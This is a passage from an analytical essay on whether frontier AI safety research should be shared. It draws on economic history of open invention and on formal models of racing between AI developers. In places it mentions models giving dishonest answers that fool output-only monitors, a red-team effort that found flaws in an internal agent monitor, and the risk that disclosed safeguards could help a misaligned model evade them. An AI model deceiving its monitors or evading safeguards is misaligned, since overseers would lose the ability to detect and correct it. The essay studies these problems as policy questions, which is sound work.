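They study "frontier AI safety claims", which are published statements about how safe a highly capable general-purpose model is and which could influence regulation, technical standards or purchasing. They separate descriptive claims, such as "The model refused 94% of the harmful requests in this test", from normative ones, such as "The model is safe enough to release", which require someone to decide that 94% is enough. They argue that researchers in most of machine learning disclose more when a result matters more,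 but that those in frontier safety often disclose less. They call this an "evidential inversion".

| Type of claim | Consequence | Can others reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard image-recognition test | Low to moderate | Yes, with public code, weights and test data |
| Score on a general capability test | Moderate | Partly, since developers often release the questions |
| Pass rate on a safety test | High | Rarely, since developers give only a summary figure |
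| Finding that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons | Very high | Hardly at all, since developers describe the test in prose |
| Overall judgement of the risk to society | Shapes government policy | Almost never |

Vishwarupe and colleagues graded by judgement, drawing on two published indexes of company practice, and did not try to reproduce a sample of claims. Disclosure also becomes more dangerous further down the table. Anyone can download a set of photographs without harm, whereas a full test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons would contain material that such people want. Part of the inversion may therefore reflect sensible caution, but caution does not explain why a developer would omit its scoring system's error rate or its threshold for "safe".

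Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index, and the average for major developers had fallen by 9 points in a year. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model may simply remember the answers. One paper found that reported differences between attacks on AI safeguards often came from how people measured success and had little to do with the quality of the attacks. Another found that frontier models could give dishonest answers that fooled every monitor it tested that looked only at the output.

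Those last two findings support the proposal less directly than Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest. They show that safety tests can measure the wrong thing, and an outsider who reruns such a test will get the same misleading result. Disclosure helps because a reader who can see the prompts and scoring instructions might notice the fault.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors list each safety claim in a paper and place it in one of three tiers. By default, authors would publish everything needed to repeat the test behind the claim. Where publication would be dangerous, a small confidential panel would examine the material instead. If even the panel cannot see it, authors could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

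The deception probe shows how this would work. Suppose a company submits a paper with three claims about it.

- **The probe catches 85% of lies in a public collection.** The company releases the code and scores, and anyone can repeat the test.
- **The probe catches enough dangerous lies from the company's unreleased model to make that model safe to use.** The panel examines the lies and the threshold in private and publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate.
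- **Ninety days of internal use produced no serious incident.** The company will not show its records to anyone, so readers may take this as context and nothing more.

Authors would also have to state which model version they tested, whether the test took place in real use, what other safeguards were running and how uncertain the result was. Companies would give up very little secrecy by disclosing this.

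Under the three-stage plan, NeurIPS would add five questions to its author checklist in the first year. In the second year, it would test a confidential panel of five to seven academics and government specialists on up to five papers. In the third, it would introduce labels for readers and penalties for authors, including rejection for those who claim secrecy in bad faith.

The most serious objection Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that companies would stop submitting papers. They reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence. This reply may hold for researchers who care about their scientific reputation, but companies justify releasing their models mainly in system cards and risk reports on their own websites, which a conference cannot regulate. Industry's falling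 share of conference papers also suggests that companies would not find it hard to stop submitting.

The proposal also covers only what a company decides to say. It would make a published success more believable, but it would give nobody a reason to publish a probe that failed, and the case for pooling early research depends heavily on sharing such failures.

### Research that leaves no public record

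Companies do not disclose how much safety research they keep private, so outsiders cannot calculate the share that gets published. That share can fall even as the number of papers rises. Suppose a company completes 25 safety projects in one year and publishes 20, then completes 100 the next year and publishes 30. Outsiders can see that it published 50% more, but not that the share it published fell from 80% to 30%.

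Even the company might struggle to produce the missing number, because there is no agreed unit to count. An abandoned experiment, a small fix to a training run and a finished study could each count as one project. French-Owen's "most" and the OpenAI researcher's claim that most work on catastrophic risk is public could both be true if the two people were counting different things.

The problem is greater for models that developers use internally before anyone else knows about them. Charnock and colleagues collect what companies have disclosed about this use. Anthropic said that its staff used Mythos widely late in its development and reported that it made them about four times as productive on average. OpenAI said that researchers used Codex, its programming system, to monitor and debug a training run. Outsiders can learn from these disclosures that internal use is extensive, but not how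 often the models misbehaved or which safeguards caught the misbehavior.

Outside checks have found faults that the developers missed. At Anthropic's invitation, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the company uses to monitor its internal agents. He discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which safeguards they apply to internal models, including any probes, and how hard they have tried to defeat those safeguards. They accept that the details could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the safeguards, so they would share them only with regulators and trusted outsiders. Governments have begun to require some such reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's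 code of practice calls for a description of how a model has been used. OpenAI has endorsed SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which emphasise public reporting of safety incidents. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use or what they should make public. A company could therefore probably comply with both without telling anyone that it had tried a deception probe and abandoned it.

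## Evidence from earlier technologies on sharing early results

When a frontier developer abandons a deception probe without telling anyone, outsiders cannot work out what they have lost. Economists have more evidence about older technologies, because some firms shared their early results, others guarded them, and records exist of what other people did next in both cases. These records help show whether openness leads to more or better follow-on work than restriction.

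### Blast furnaces and pumping engines

In *Collective invention*, the economic historian Robert Allen (1983) gave that name to the free exchange of technical information among rival firms. He studied the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Nuvolari (2001) reports in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* that ironmakers there spent little on research but told their competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well each one ran. Firms used this information to build taller furnaces with a hotter air blast, in many small steps, and their fuel use and costs fell. But one district's progress cannot show how fast the furnaces would have improved if the firms had not shared this information.

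Nuvolari's own case allows a comparison over time. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall used steam engines to pump out water. Coal was expensive there because it came by sea from Wales, so engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

| Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| Best version of the older Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 |
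| James Watt's engine, early version | 18 |
| Watt's engine, fully developed | 26 |
| Cornish engines, 1821 | 28 on average, 47 for the best |
| Cornish engines, early 1840s | Over 50 on average, over 100 for the best |

Watt patented his improvement to the steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent until 1800. He and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the money they saved on fuel. The patent was broad, and the partners refused to license it to engineers who wanted to improve the engine. One of them, Jonathan Hornblower, had developed an engine with two cylinders in 1781 but could not perfect it without risking a lawsuit. Some mine owners installed engines that infringed the patent, and in 1799 the courts ruled for Boulton and Watt.

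After the patent expired, the mine owners enjoyed the end of the royalties and neglected their engines for about ten years, which suggests that the patent had not been the only obstacle to improvement. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly journal, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on the design, operation and performance of each engine, to spread the best methods and make the engineers compete. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall that he did not patent, and it became the standard design. Duty then rose for decades.

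Allen and Potts expect a commons to form first and private ownership to follow. The reverse happened in Cornwall, where the mines began to share only after a monopoly had ended, and partly because they had resented it. Steam pumping was also a century old by then. The theory can accommodate this if high-pressure steam counts as a new technology with its own uncertainties, but a theory that can count each new design as a new technology is harder to refute. The decade between the end of the monopoly and the start of sharing matters more for policy. It suggests that removing ownership does not create a commons unless somebody also collects and publishes results.

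The evidence that the journal caused the improvement is suggestive but not strong. High-pressure steam arrived at the same time and would have raised duty somewhat even without the journal. Nuvolari wrote in 2001 that sharing "resulted in" faster progress. *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, a later article by Bessen and Nuvolari, says more cautiously that sharing and faster progress went together. It also gives accounts for seven mines. Dolcoath, which reported on its engines most often, paid its investors about £20 for every £1 they put in. But among the other six, the mine that reported least did best, and one that reported fairly often lost most of its investors' money. Profits probably depended more on the ore than on the pumps.

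Several features of Cornwall made sharing easier. Nobody had a theory good enough to predict how an engine would perform, so engineers learned mainly by comparing existing ones. Investors usually held shares in several mines and gained when the whole district improved. Engineers worked for many mines, and a published record of a good engine brought them more work. Researchers likewise have to try deception probes to find out how well they work, and those who want a reputation have a similar reason to publish. But a company's owners who want it to beat its rivals lack the Cornish investors' reason to share. This difference may also help to explain why self-driving car companies guard their crash data, while Cornish mines published the results of even their worst pumps.

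### Why firms shared for a time and then stopped

Bessen and Nuvolari compare Cornwall with two American industries in which rivals shared what they knew.

| | Power weaving | Bessemer steel rails | Cornish engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of sharing | 1817–1833 | 1867–1877 | 1811–1870 |
| Improvement | Labour per yard of coarse cloth fell 79% from the handloom level | The price of rails, less the cost of pig iron, fell 78% | Average duty nearly doubled after 1821 |
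| What firms competed against | Handlooms and British imports | Iron rails and British imports | Mines elsewhere in the world |
| What happened at the end | Power looms had replaced handlooms for coarse cloth | Steel had over half the rail market, and the mills stopped admitting new members to their patent pool | Cheaper mines elsewhere undercut Cornwall |

Bessen and Nuvolari argue that a firm can share an invention without losing the profit from it while an older technology still supplies much of the market. Economists usually assume that sharing destroys this profit, because rivals copy the invention and cut their prices. But suppose the old method costs $10 a unit and the new one $6, and that firms using the new method cannot expand fast enough to meet demand. The price stays near $10. If one of these firms finds a way to cut its cost to $5, it earns about $5 a unit whether or not it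 tells the others. Once the new method has replaced the old, competition pushes the price down to $6, and the firm earns $1 a unit if it keeps its improvement secret and nothing if it shares it.

A shortage of people who could build and run the machines limited expansion in both American industries. The Boston Manufacturing Company patented its power loom in 1815 and began selling licences, but largely stopped in 1823. A licence brought in a one-time $15 per loom, while a loom in the company's own mill earned over $200 a year. Between 1817 and 1823 the company made $8,354 from licences and paid its shareholders $718,000. It gained more when its mechanics built looms for its own mills than when they supported licensees.

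In Bessen and Nuvolari's account, firms stop sharing when they begin to compete mainly with one another instead of with an older technology. This adds a third reason for sharing to end, alongside falling uncertainty (Allen and Potts) and rising stakes and capital needs (Barnett). A frontier AI developer would lose little by giving away a safety method if demand exceeded its computing capacity and most of its customers would otherwise go without AI. It could lose a lot if it were competing with a rival for the same contract. The model assumes that no firm is large enough to influence prices, which is a poor fit for an industry with a few very large developers.

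The Bessemer mills shared knowledge within a closed group. They held the patents jointly, and a licence obliged each mill to open its plant to the other members. Their engineers met often, and one of them recalled that "What each of us knew was common to all". This looks much like Barnett's sharing core inside a property perimeter. Patents mattered less in weaving, where the scarcity of skilled mechanics gave firms most of their protection.

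### Human genes under one company's terms

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) comes much closer to isolating the effect of sharing than histories of single industries, which cannot separate it from other changes at the time. It uses the fact that two organisations sequenced the human genome at about the same time and treated the results differently.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and in 1996 its laboratories agreed to post their data on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, began its own effort in 1999 and released an incomplete draft in 2001. Celera used contracts to control access to the genes it had sequenced until the public project had sequenced them again, which it finished doing in 2003. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute them or use them commercially, but anyone who wanted to sell a product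 based on a gene had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the data would be free within two years.

Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of those known. Williams compared them with 2,851 other genes from the same year, using databases of research on links between genes and traits, including diseases.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
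|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative evidence of a link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences exaggerate the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had deliberately targeted some genes that doctors already considered important, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. Adjusting for how much had been published on each gene before 2001 cuts the gap in publications from 0.9 to 0.3. After this and other adjustments, the shortfall is about 12% to 35%, depending on the outcome. Williams summarises the effect as a reduction of 20–30%.

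Williams then followed the same genes over time, which controls for lasting differences in how promising they were. Publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. If researchers had done the work earlier and waited for the restrictions to end before publishing, there would have been a sudden burst of publications, but there was none.

The most convincing comparison is among Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and how much scientists had already published about a gene did not predict the year in which it was re-sequenced. The genes re-sequenced in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the 2002 group, but knowledge about their links to traits lagged for years. The data are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year under Celera's terms.

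The size of the effect is surprising because Celera had formally allowed academics to use its data for research. Williams suggests several reasons. A company that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which might then develop the product itself. Celera's scientists could not think of every use for the genes, and negotiations could fail because Celera did not know what it would cost another company to develop a product. Some academics were also unsure what the contract permitted, and one did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

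A developer that offers a probe to outside researchers under a vague confidentiality agreement could deter them in the same way. The developer might believe it had opened its research, while researchers who feared breaking the agreement worked on something else.

The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera with this. Everyone may therefore have had most of the genome sooner because a private company hoped to profit from part of it. Williams's results show how much the restrictions reduced research once the data existed. A funder could have prevented that loss and kept the benefit of Celera's work by paying the company a lump sum to release its gene data. Some of the missing research may also have moved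 to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller.

### Gene patents and engineered mice

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, asked the same question about patents on human genes. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others, so whether an applicant gets a patent depends partly on luck. They found no comparable effect. On average, patents made no important difference to later research or product development.

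Both results can be right, because Celera's contract and a patent exclude people in different ways. Researchers had to agree to Celera's terms before they could see its data. A patent is public, so scientists can read it without signing anything, and if their research infringes it, they face a problem only if the owner finds out and objects. The public project had also posted every gene in Celera's draft by 2003, so a patent could no longer keep anyone from seeing the sequence.

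A small average effect does not mean that every patent is harmless. Watt's steam engine patent was broad, and Boulton and Watt enforced it vigorously against the people best placed to improve the engine. Gene patents may have had little effect partly because most of their owners did not enforce them this way.

This suggests that a patent on a published deception probe design would hold back other researchers less than a contract controlling who could see the results. A company that controls the model's weights is in a position closer to Celera's than to a patent holder's, since nobody can study the probe on that model without the company's permission. Its control also lasts longer than Celera's did, because no public project is about to release the same weights.

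Evidence on genetically engineered mice supports the same conclusion as the evidence on Celera. The chemical company DuPont held rights over certain mice used to study disease, and it restricted how scientists could use and share them. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made access much easier for academics. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research that built on mice the agreements did not cover, before and after the change. Williams reports from an earlier draft of the study that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20–40% relative to papers on the other mice.

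Murray's study, whose co-authors included Aghion, Dewatripont and Stern, partly tested the model in which free researchers open up new lines of work. The results supported the model. Much of the extra research went in new directions, so the restrictions had been reducing the variety of research as well as the amount. Neither this study nor Williams's shows whether DuPont or Celera would have done the original work without the prospect of owning it.

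### An experiment on when to disclose

In all these cases, people shared or withheld things that already worked. The team with the probe also has to decide whether to release it half-finished. The most direct evidence on this comes from a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They divided programmers in a computational biology contest into comparable groups with different disclosure rules. Under intermediate disclosure, participants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while the others had no access to such solutions until the end.

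| | Disclosure during the work | Disclosure only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Fewer people took part | More people took part |
| Effort | Lower | Higher |
| Variety | People converged on the approaches that were scoring well | People tried a wider range of approaches |
| Performance | Better on average | Worse on average, and more uneven |

Arrow's reasoning would predict the drop in entry and effort, since people gain less from a good idea when competitors can use it immediately. But the programmers who could see one another's work still did better on average, because wasting less time on poor approaches more than made up for the lost effort.

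The loss of variety is the more worrying drawback for early research. Suppose the best approach to a problem is an unusual one that any team working alone has a 5% chance of trying. If 30 teams work without seeing one another's results, the chance that at least one of them tries it is 79%. If 5 teams choose independently and publish, and the other 25 copy whichever approach looks best, the chance falls to 23%. If none of the 5 tries it, all 30 teams will end up refining an ordinary idea and may never learn that a better one existed.

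The experiment therefore complicates the case for a commons while uncertainty is high. Arrow wanted both free information and many parallel approaches, but in this contest free information reduced the number of approaches.

Openness increased variety in the study of mice and reduced it in the contest, probably because people were sharing different things. A mouse is a research tool, and scientists with better access to it can ask many new questions. A contest entry is a scored answer to one question, so everyone can see which entry is winning and copy it. If this explanation is right, a pool for deception probes should share its collections of lies, access to models and records of failure as early as possible, because these help people whatever approach they take. It could wait a few months to share complete probe designs, until several groups had each tried their own. No one has tested this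 mix of early and delayed sharing in AI safety research.

Copying does not always eliminate all variety. Cornish engineers published everything about their engines for decades, yet some kept building two-cylinder engines after most had adopted Trevithick's design. They worked for different mines over many years, whereas the programmers had a single target in a short contest.

The contest also had a reliable score, which safety research often lacks, so the programmers converged on approaches that actually worked better. Researchers who rank probes by how well they catch staged lies might converge on one that fails against a model with a serious reason to deceive. Early disclosure would then spread the mistake faster, unless it also gave people what they needed to show that the score was misleading.

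### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

The best-designed studies suggest that restricting access to a research input reduces the work others do with it, and that this loss can outlast the restriction. The same probably applies to interpretability tools and test data, which are also research inputs. The loss could matter more in AI. If a company keeps a probe to itself for a year and replaces its models every year, outsiders can start improving the probe only after the model it was built for has been replaced.

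However, geneticists who could freely use Celera's data already had laboratories, whereas many outside safety researchers have no frontier model to run a probe on. Publishing a probe's design alone might therefore increase research by much less than Williams found.

The studies also measure useful output, such as papers, diagnostic tests, cheaper cloth and better engines. They treat more follow-on work as a gain, which is reasonable for research on genes linked to disease. But safety research can have dual-use results. Suppose opening up a new training method raises the number of projects that build on it from 80 to 100, and a quarter of these projects mainly make models more capable. Openness then adds 15 safety projects and 5 capability projects. If each capability project does more than three times as much harm as a safety project does good, the extra work does net harm, even though a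 study that counted projects would record a 25% improvement.

Few of these cases involved dangerous knowledge. A rival who learned that a mine's pump was inefficient could not use that fact to flood the mine, but a list of lies that a probe misses would help someone evade the probe. The historical record therefore provides little evidence about findings whose publication might do harm, and the arguments for withholding them must be judged on other evidence.

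Another weakness of the industrial histories is that people chose them because sharing had occurred and something important had come of it. Suppose 100 groups set up pools and 20 produce something valuable. If historians write about 15 of the successes and only 4 of the failures, nearly 80% of the recorded pools will be successes, although the true rate was 20%. Allen and Potts suggest that earlier economists may have overlooked innovation commons because they do not last long. If so, the failed ones must be even harder to find. Barnett's objection to generalising from a few well-known successes applies here too. Pooling can also slow research, as the American government alleged it did when car makers pooled their work on smog control.

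The same bias also makes ownership look more successful. Nuvolari points out that historians of the Industrial Revolution have concentrated on individual inventors such as Watt and paid less attention to the many small improvements that nobody owned. Inventors whose patents earned nothing are at least as easy to forget as pools that produced nothing. Bessen and Nuvolari's three cases show that rivals can share early results and still make money, but they cannot show how often this happens. The studies of genes and mice are less affected by this bias, because the researchers compared restricted and unrestricted items within the same field and included those that led to nothing.

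## What formal models say about rivals who share findings

The studies of mice, genes and pumping engines counted what people built on shared results, but did not measure whether sharing made rivals hurry or take more risks. That question matters more when the rivals are developing powerful AI. Philosophers and economists have studied such races with mathematical models. These models can show which assumptions an argument for or against pooling depends on, though not what real companies will do.

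### When sharing speeds everyone up equally

In 2017 the philosopher Michael Strevens tried to explain why scientists who compete for credit still share their results. In his model, research groups race towards one discovery, and the first to make it gets all the credit. If sharing speeds up every group by the same factor, each group's chance of finishing first stays the same.

Suppose group A makes an average of 2 discoveries a year and group B makes 1, and that discoveries are equally likely at any moment. A's chance of making the first discovery is its share of the combined rate, 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. The average wait for that discovery is one-third of a year, or four months. Now suppose the groups share everything and both rates double. A's chance is 4/(4 + 2), which is still two-thirds, but the average wait falls to two months.

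Strevens found the same for two other effects of sharing. Sharing might bring every group's discovery forward by the same number of months, or raise the chance that a group ever makes the discovery. Neither effect changes who wins a race that both groups would eventually have finished. The second gives selfish groups the clearest reason to share. Suppose each group has a 40% chance of ever succeeding, sharing raises this to 60%, and A wins two-thirds of the races that both would finish.

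| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the discovery first | 35% | 48% |
| B makes the discovery first | 29% | 36% |
| Nobody makes it | 36% | 16% |

Sharing findings lowers both groups' risk of failure, but the slower group does not always gain overall. If sharing raised each group's chance of success from 75% to 100%, the chance of the slower group, B, finishing first would fall from 37.5% to 33%, because B would no longer win the races in which A would have failed without sharing.

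Each group would do better still by reading the others' results and keeping its own secret, so Strevens treats sharing as a contract that scientists have reason to sign. He shows that sharing everything is better for them than sharing nothing. Another rule, such as requiring stronger groups to share more, might be even better, but he argues that it would take too much effort to run. For example, members would have to agree on what counts as a unit of information.

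The result fails when some groups gain more speed than others. Suppose sharing raises A's rate from 2 to 3 and B's from 1 to 3. The average wait is again two months, but A's chance of finishing first drops from two-thirds to a half. If the discovery is worth $12 million to the winner, A's expected prize falls from $8 million to $6 million. A would rather keep its results secret and wait four months, and B then has no reason to share either. People who run leading AI companies probably tend to think they are ahead, so several of them could each believe their company is in A's position.

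A deception probe that only detects lies should not help anyone build a more capable model sooner. Sharing it would therefore leave each developer's odds of winning the race about the same, so a developer with any concern for safety would gain from an agreement to share such findings. A developer without that concern would gain very little, because the agreement would not help it build a more capable model sooner. The agreement would also be harder to maintain if it covered methods like RLHF, which make models more useful, or any safety method that wins customers.

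Strevens assumes that more information always helps. Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, modeled scientific communities and found that scientists who heard from only a few colleagues sometimes reached the right answer more reliably than those who heard from everyone. Later work found that this result depends a good deal on the numbers chosen for the model. The result does fit the programming contest, in which people who could see one another's entries tried fewer approaches.

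### Credit for each published stage

Scientists often publish results before a project is finished, without a contract that requires it. The philosopher Remco Heesen modelled a project with several stages, in which the first scientist to publish a stage gets the credit for it. A scientist who completes a stage can publish immediately and collect the credit, or keep the result secret and start the next stage ahead of everyone else. A scientist who waits risks losing the credit to someone else who completes the same stage and publishes first.

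Take two equally fast scientists and two equally difficult stages, worth c₁ and c₂ in credit. The first scientist has just completed stage one. If she publishes, she collects c₁ and has an even chance of winning stage two. If she keeps quiet, there is an even chance that she completes stage two before her rival completes stage one, and she then collects everything. Otherwise the rival publishes stage one, and they compete for stage two on equal terms. Her expected credit is

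- publish: c₁ + ½c₂
- keep quiet: ½c₁ + ¾c₂

With 50 points of credit for each stage, a researcher expects 75 points if she publishes and 62.5 if she doesn't. With 10 points for the first stage and 90 for the second, she expects 55 if she publishes and 72.5 if she doesn't. Publishing gives her more expected credit as long as the first stage carries more than a third of the total.

Heesen proved a more general result for any number of stages and for scientists who work at different speeds. The scientists publish whenever they can if credit is proportional to the difficulty of each stage, or if early stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty than late ones. As the example shows, publishing can still be worthwhile when this condition narrowly fails.

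The condition probably fails for companies doing capability research, because an AI company earns most of its money at the last stage, when it has a model to sell, however hard the earlier stages were. It is less clear whether the condition fails for safety research. If a new kind of probe never becomes a product, the last stage offers no large reward to protect, and early papers may bring a company most of the reputation it will ever get from the work. But if the company plans to use a model's honesty as a selling point, the last stage is again the most valuable.

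A company's researchers may also face different rewards from the company. They can take credit for a paper to their next job, so Heesen's condition may well hold for them. But unlike the scientists in Heesen's model, who decide for themselves whether to share their findings, they need permission to publish, and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said it can be hard to get.

### Three companies that share one danger

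In the models of Strevens and Heesen, an earlier discovery is always better. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies companies for which speed is dangerous. Three companies go through a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

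In Gan's formal model, a catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all of them stand to gain. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI models are and how fast they are improving. Safety research builds up knowledge month by month that makes every later AI model less dangerous. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the companies running dangerous AI models for longer. The first effect is larger in Gan's main case.

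Total hazard, H, is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a total hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | The value of a month: how much total hazard falls if development takes one month longer | Changes with speed |
| N | The number of companies | 3 |
| r | The discount rate: how much a company loses by waiting a month for its payoff | 0.25% a month |
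| κ | How strongly the market rewards a head start; each month ahead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08 | 0.075 a month |
| π | The share of the companies' total final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

Consider one company that could finish a month sooner. It runs only one of the N development programmes, so its decision adds only V/N to the total hazard. In return it saves a month of waiting, worth r, and improves its odds of winning the prize, worth κ(N − 1)π/N. It keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

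V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

**V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

With Gan's numbers, Nr is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing company therefore slows down only if another month would reduce the hazard by at least about 8.3%. When the probability of catastrophe is around 75%, that reduction lowers the probability by roughly two percentage points.

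If a common rule set one speed for all three companies, slowing down would not change anyone's odds of winning, and the whole reduction in hazard would count. The rule that is best for the companies jointly has V = r, so they would accept any month that reduces the hazard by more than 0.25%, whereas the threshold when they race is 33 times as high.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
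|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a calibrated scenario, and Gan says explicitly that they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of κ that would make racing companies spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. The 8.3% is therefore built into the scenario and is not evidence that real companies race this hard.

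The very slow common rule also depends on leaving out the money companies earn from customers along the way and the public's gains from better AI. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, the racing figure falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### What happens if companies publish every capability finding

In Gan's model, the race also disappears if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately. The companies then work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability at the same time. A company that does more research speeds up its rivals as much as itself, so it cannot improve its odds of winning. Its research also makes everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. Each company contributes one-Nth of the combined research, so an extra unit of effort brings it one-Nth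 of both the full benefit of finishing sooner and the full added hazard. The N's cancel, and the condition is V = r, as under the common rule.

Nelson and Arrow worried that a company that cannot keep its findings to itself will do too little research. In this model, the companies do much less capability research for a related reason, and this makes everyone safer.

Bostrom expected openness to have the opposite effect, because it would help rivals catch up and leave the leader less time for safety. The conclusions differ because they assume different degrees of openness. Bostrom's rivals can still overtake the leader and win, so sharing makes the race closer, whereas no one can overtake anyone else when publication is complete and immediate.

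Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this.

- **Delay.** A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. If a six-month embargo, like the one reported at Google DeepMind, put a company six months ahead of two level rivals, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to 44%.
- **Private research.** Findings that a company never publishes can still put it ahead, so it has a reason to speed up again.
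- **Foreign rivals.** Companies in other countries can read what the three publish without publishing anything themselves. The model leaves them out.

Publication could also help another company reach the frontier. With the prize and κ unchanged, the racing figure rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If each new company also brings its own danger to the total, each company may do less research, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

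Few supporters of open safety research ask companies to publish all their capability findings, and publishing half of them does not produce half of this result. Gan distinguishes publishing capability findings from publishing safety findings and from requiring companies to spend a set share of their computing power on safety. Publishing a deception probe shares only a safety finding, which does not change the competition between the companies.

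### Better safety research can lead to faster development

Gan also calculates the effect of making safety research more productive. In the main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model to 36% of what it would have been. If each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge and the companies keep their speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%.

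| Knowledge from each month of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Share for capability research after companies respond | Risk after companies respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times as much | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times as much | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as much | 32% | 95%, the most possible | 44% |

The companies speed up because delay has less danger left to remove. The reduction in danger from waiting another month falls below the 8.3% at which they are willing to wait, so they go faster until it returns to that level or they run out of computing power. Across these cases, speeding up cancels 26–34% of the safety gain.

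The companies also race harder when safety research is less productive. If each month yields only three-quarters as much knowledge, delay achieves too little to be worthwhile, so the companies spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and the risk rises to 89%.

Doing more safety research has a similar effect. If every company must put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, racing companies put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. Gan uses this to argue that the audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, could lower the risk without slowing the race.

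Pooling safety findings would presumably make safety research more productive, since companies would duplicate less work and learn from one another's failures. But reading the table as the effect of pooling is an inference, because Gan does not model companies that share safety findings. Nobody knows whether pooling would raise productivity by 25%, 5% or 100%. The model also omits dual-use findings, such as a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. Pooling such a method would shorten the race directly, in addition to the response in the table.

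Even so, the calculation helps answer the objection that companies will simply use safety research to go faster. In this scenario they do go faster, but at least two-thirds of the reduction in risk remains. They would have to respond much more strongly to eliminate it entirely. At 1.25 times the productivity, the risk would be 66% instead of 63%, still well below 75%.

### When rivals can match each other's pace

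In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about safety progress. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. There is no risk while the more advanced company's capability stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both companies face the same danger of a disaster that would end their profits.

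The companies can settle into racing, where both go as fast as possible, or into pacing, where they advance together at the speed of safety research. Pacing needs no agreement. Each company holds back because the danger would hurt it too, and because it expects its rival to hold back.

Whether racing or pacing can last depends on the hazard of going too fast. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the hazard is the same at every point above the safe level, only racing lasts when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing lasts when it is above (1 − g)α. In between, either can last. With α = 2 and β = 1, only racing lasts below 1 − g, and only pacing lasts above 2(1 − g).

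| Speed of safety research | Only racing lasts | Either can last | Only pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the companies' top speed | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
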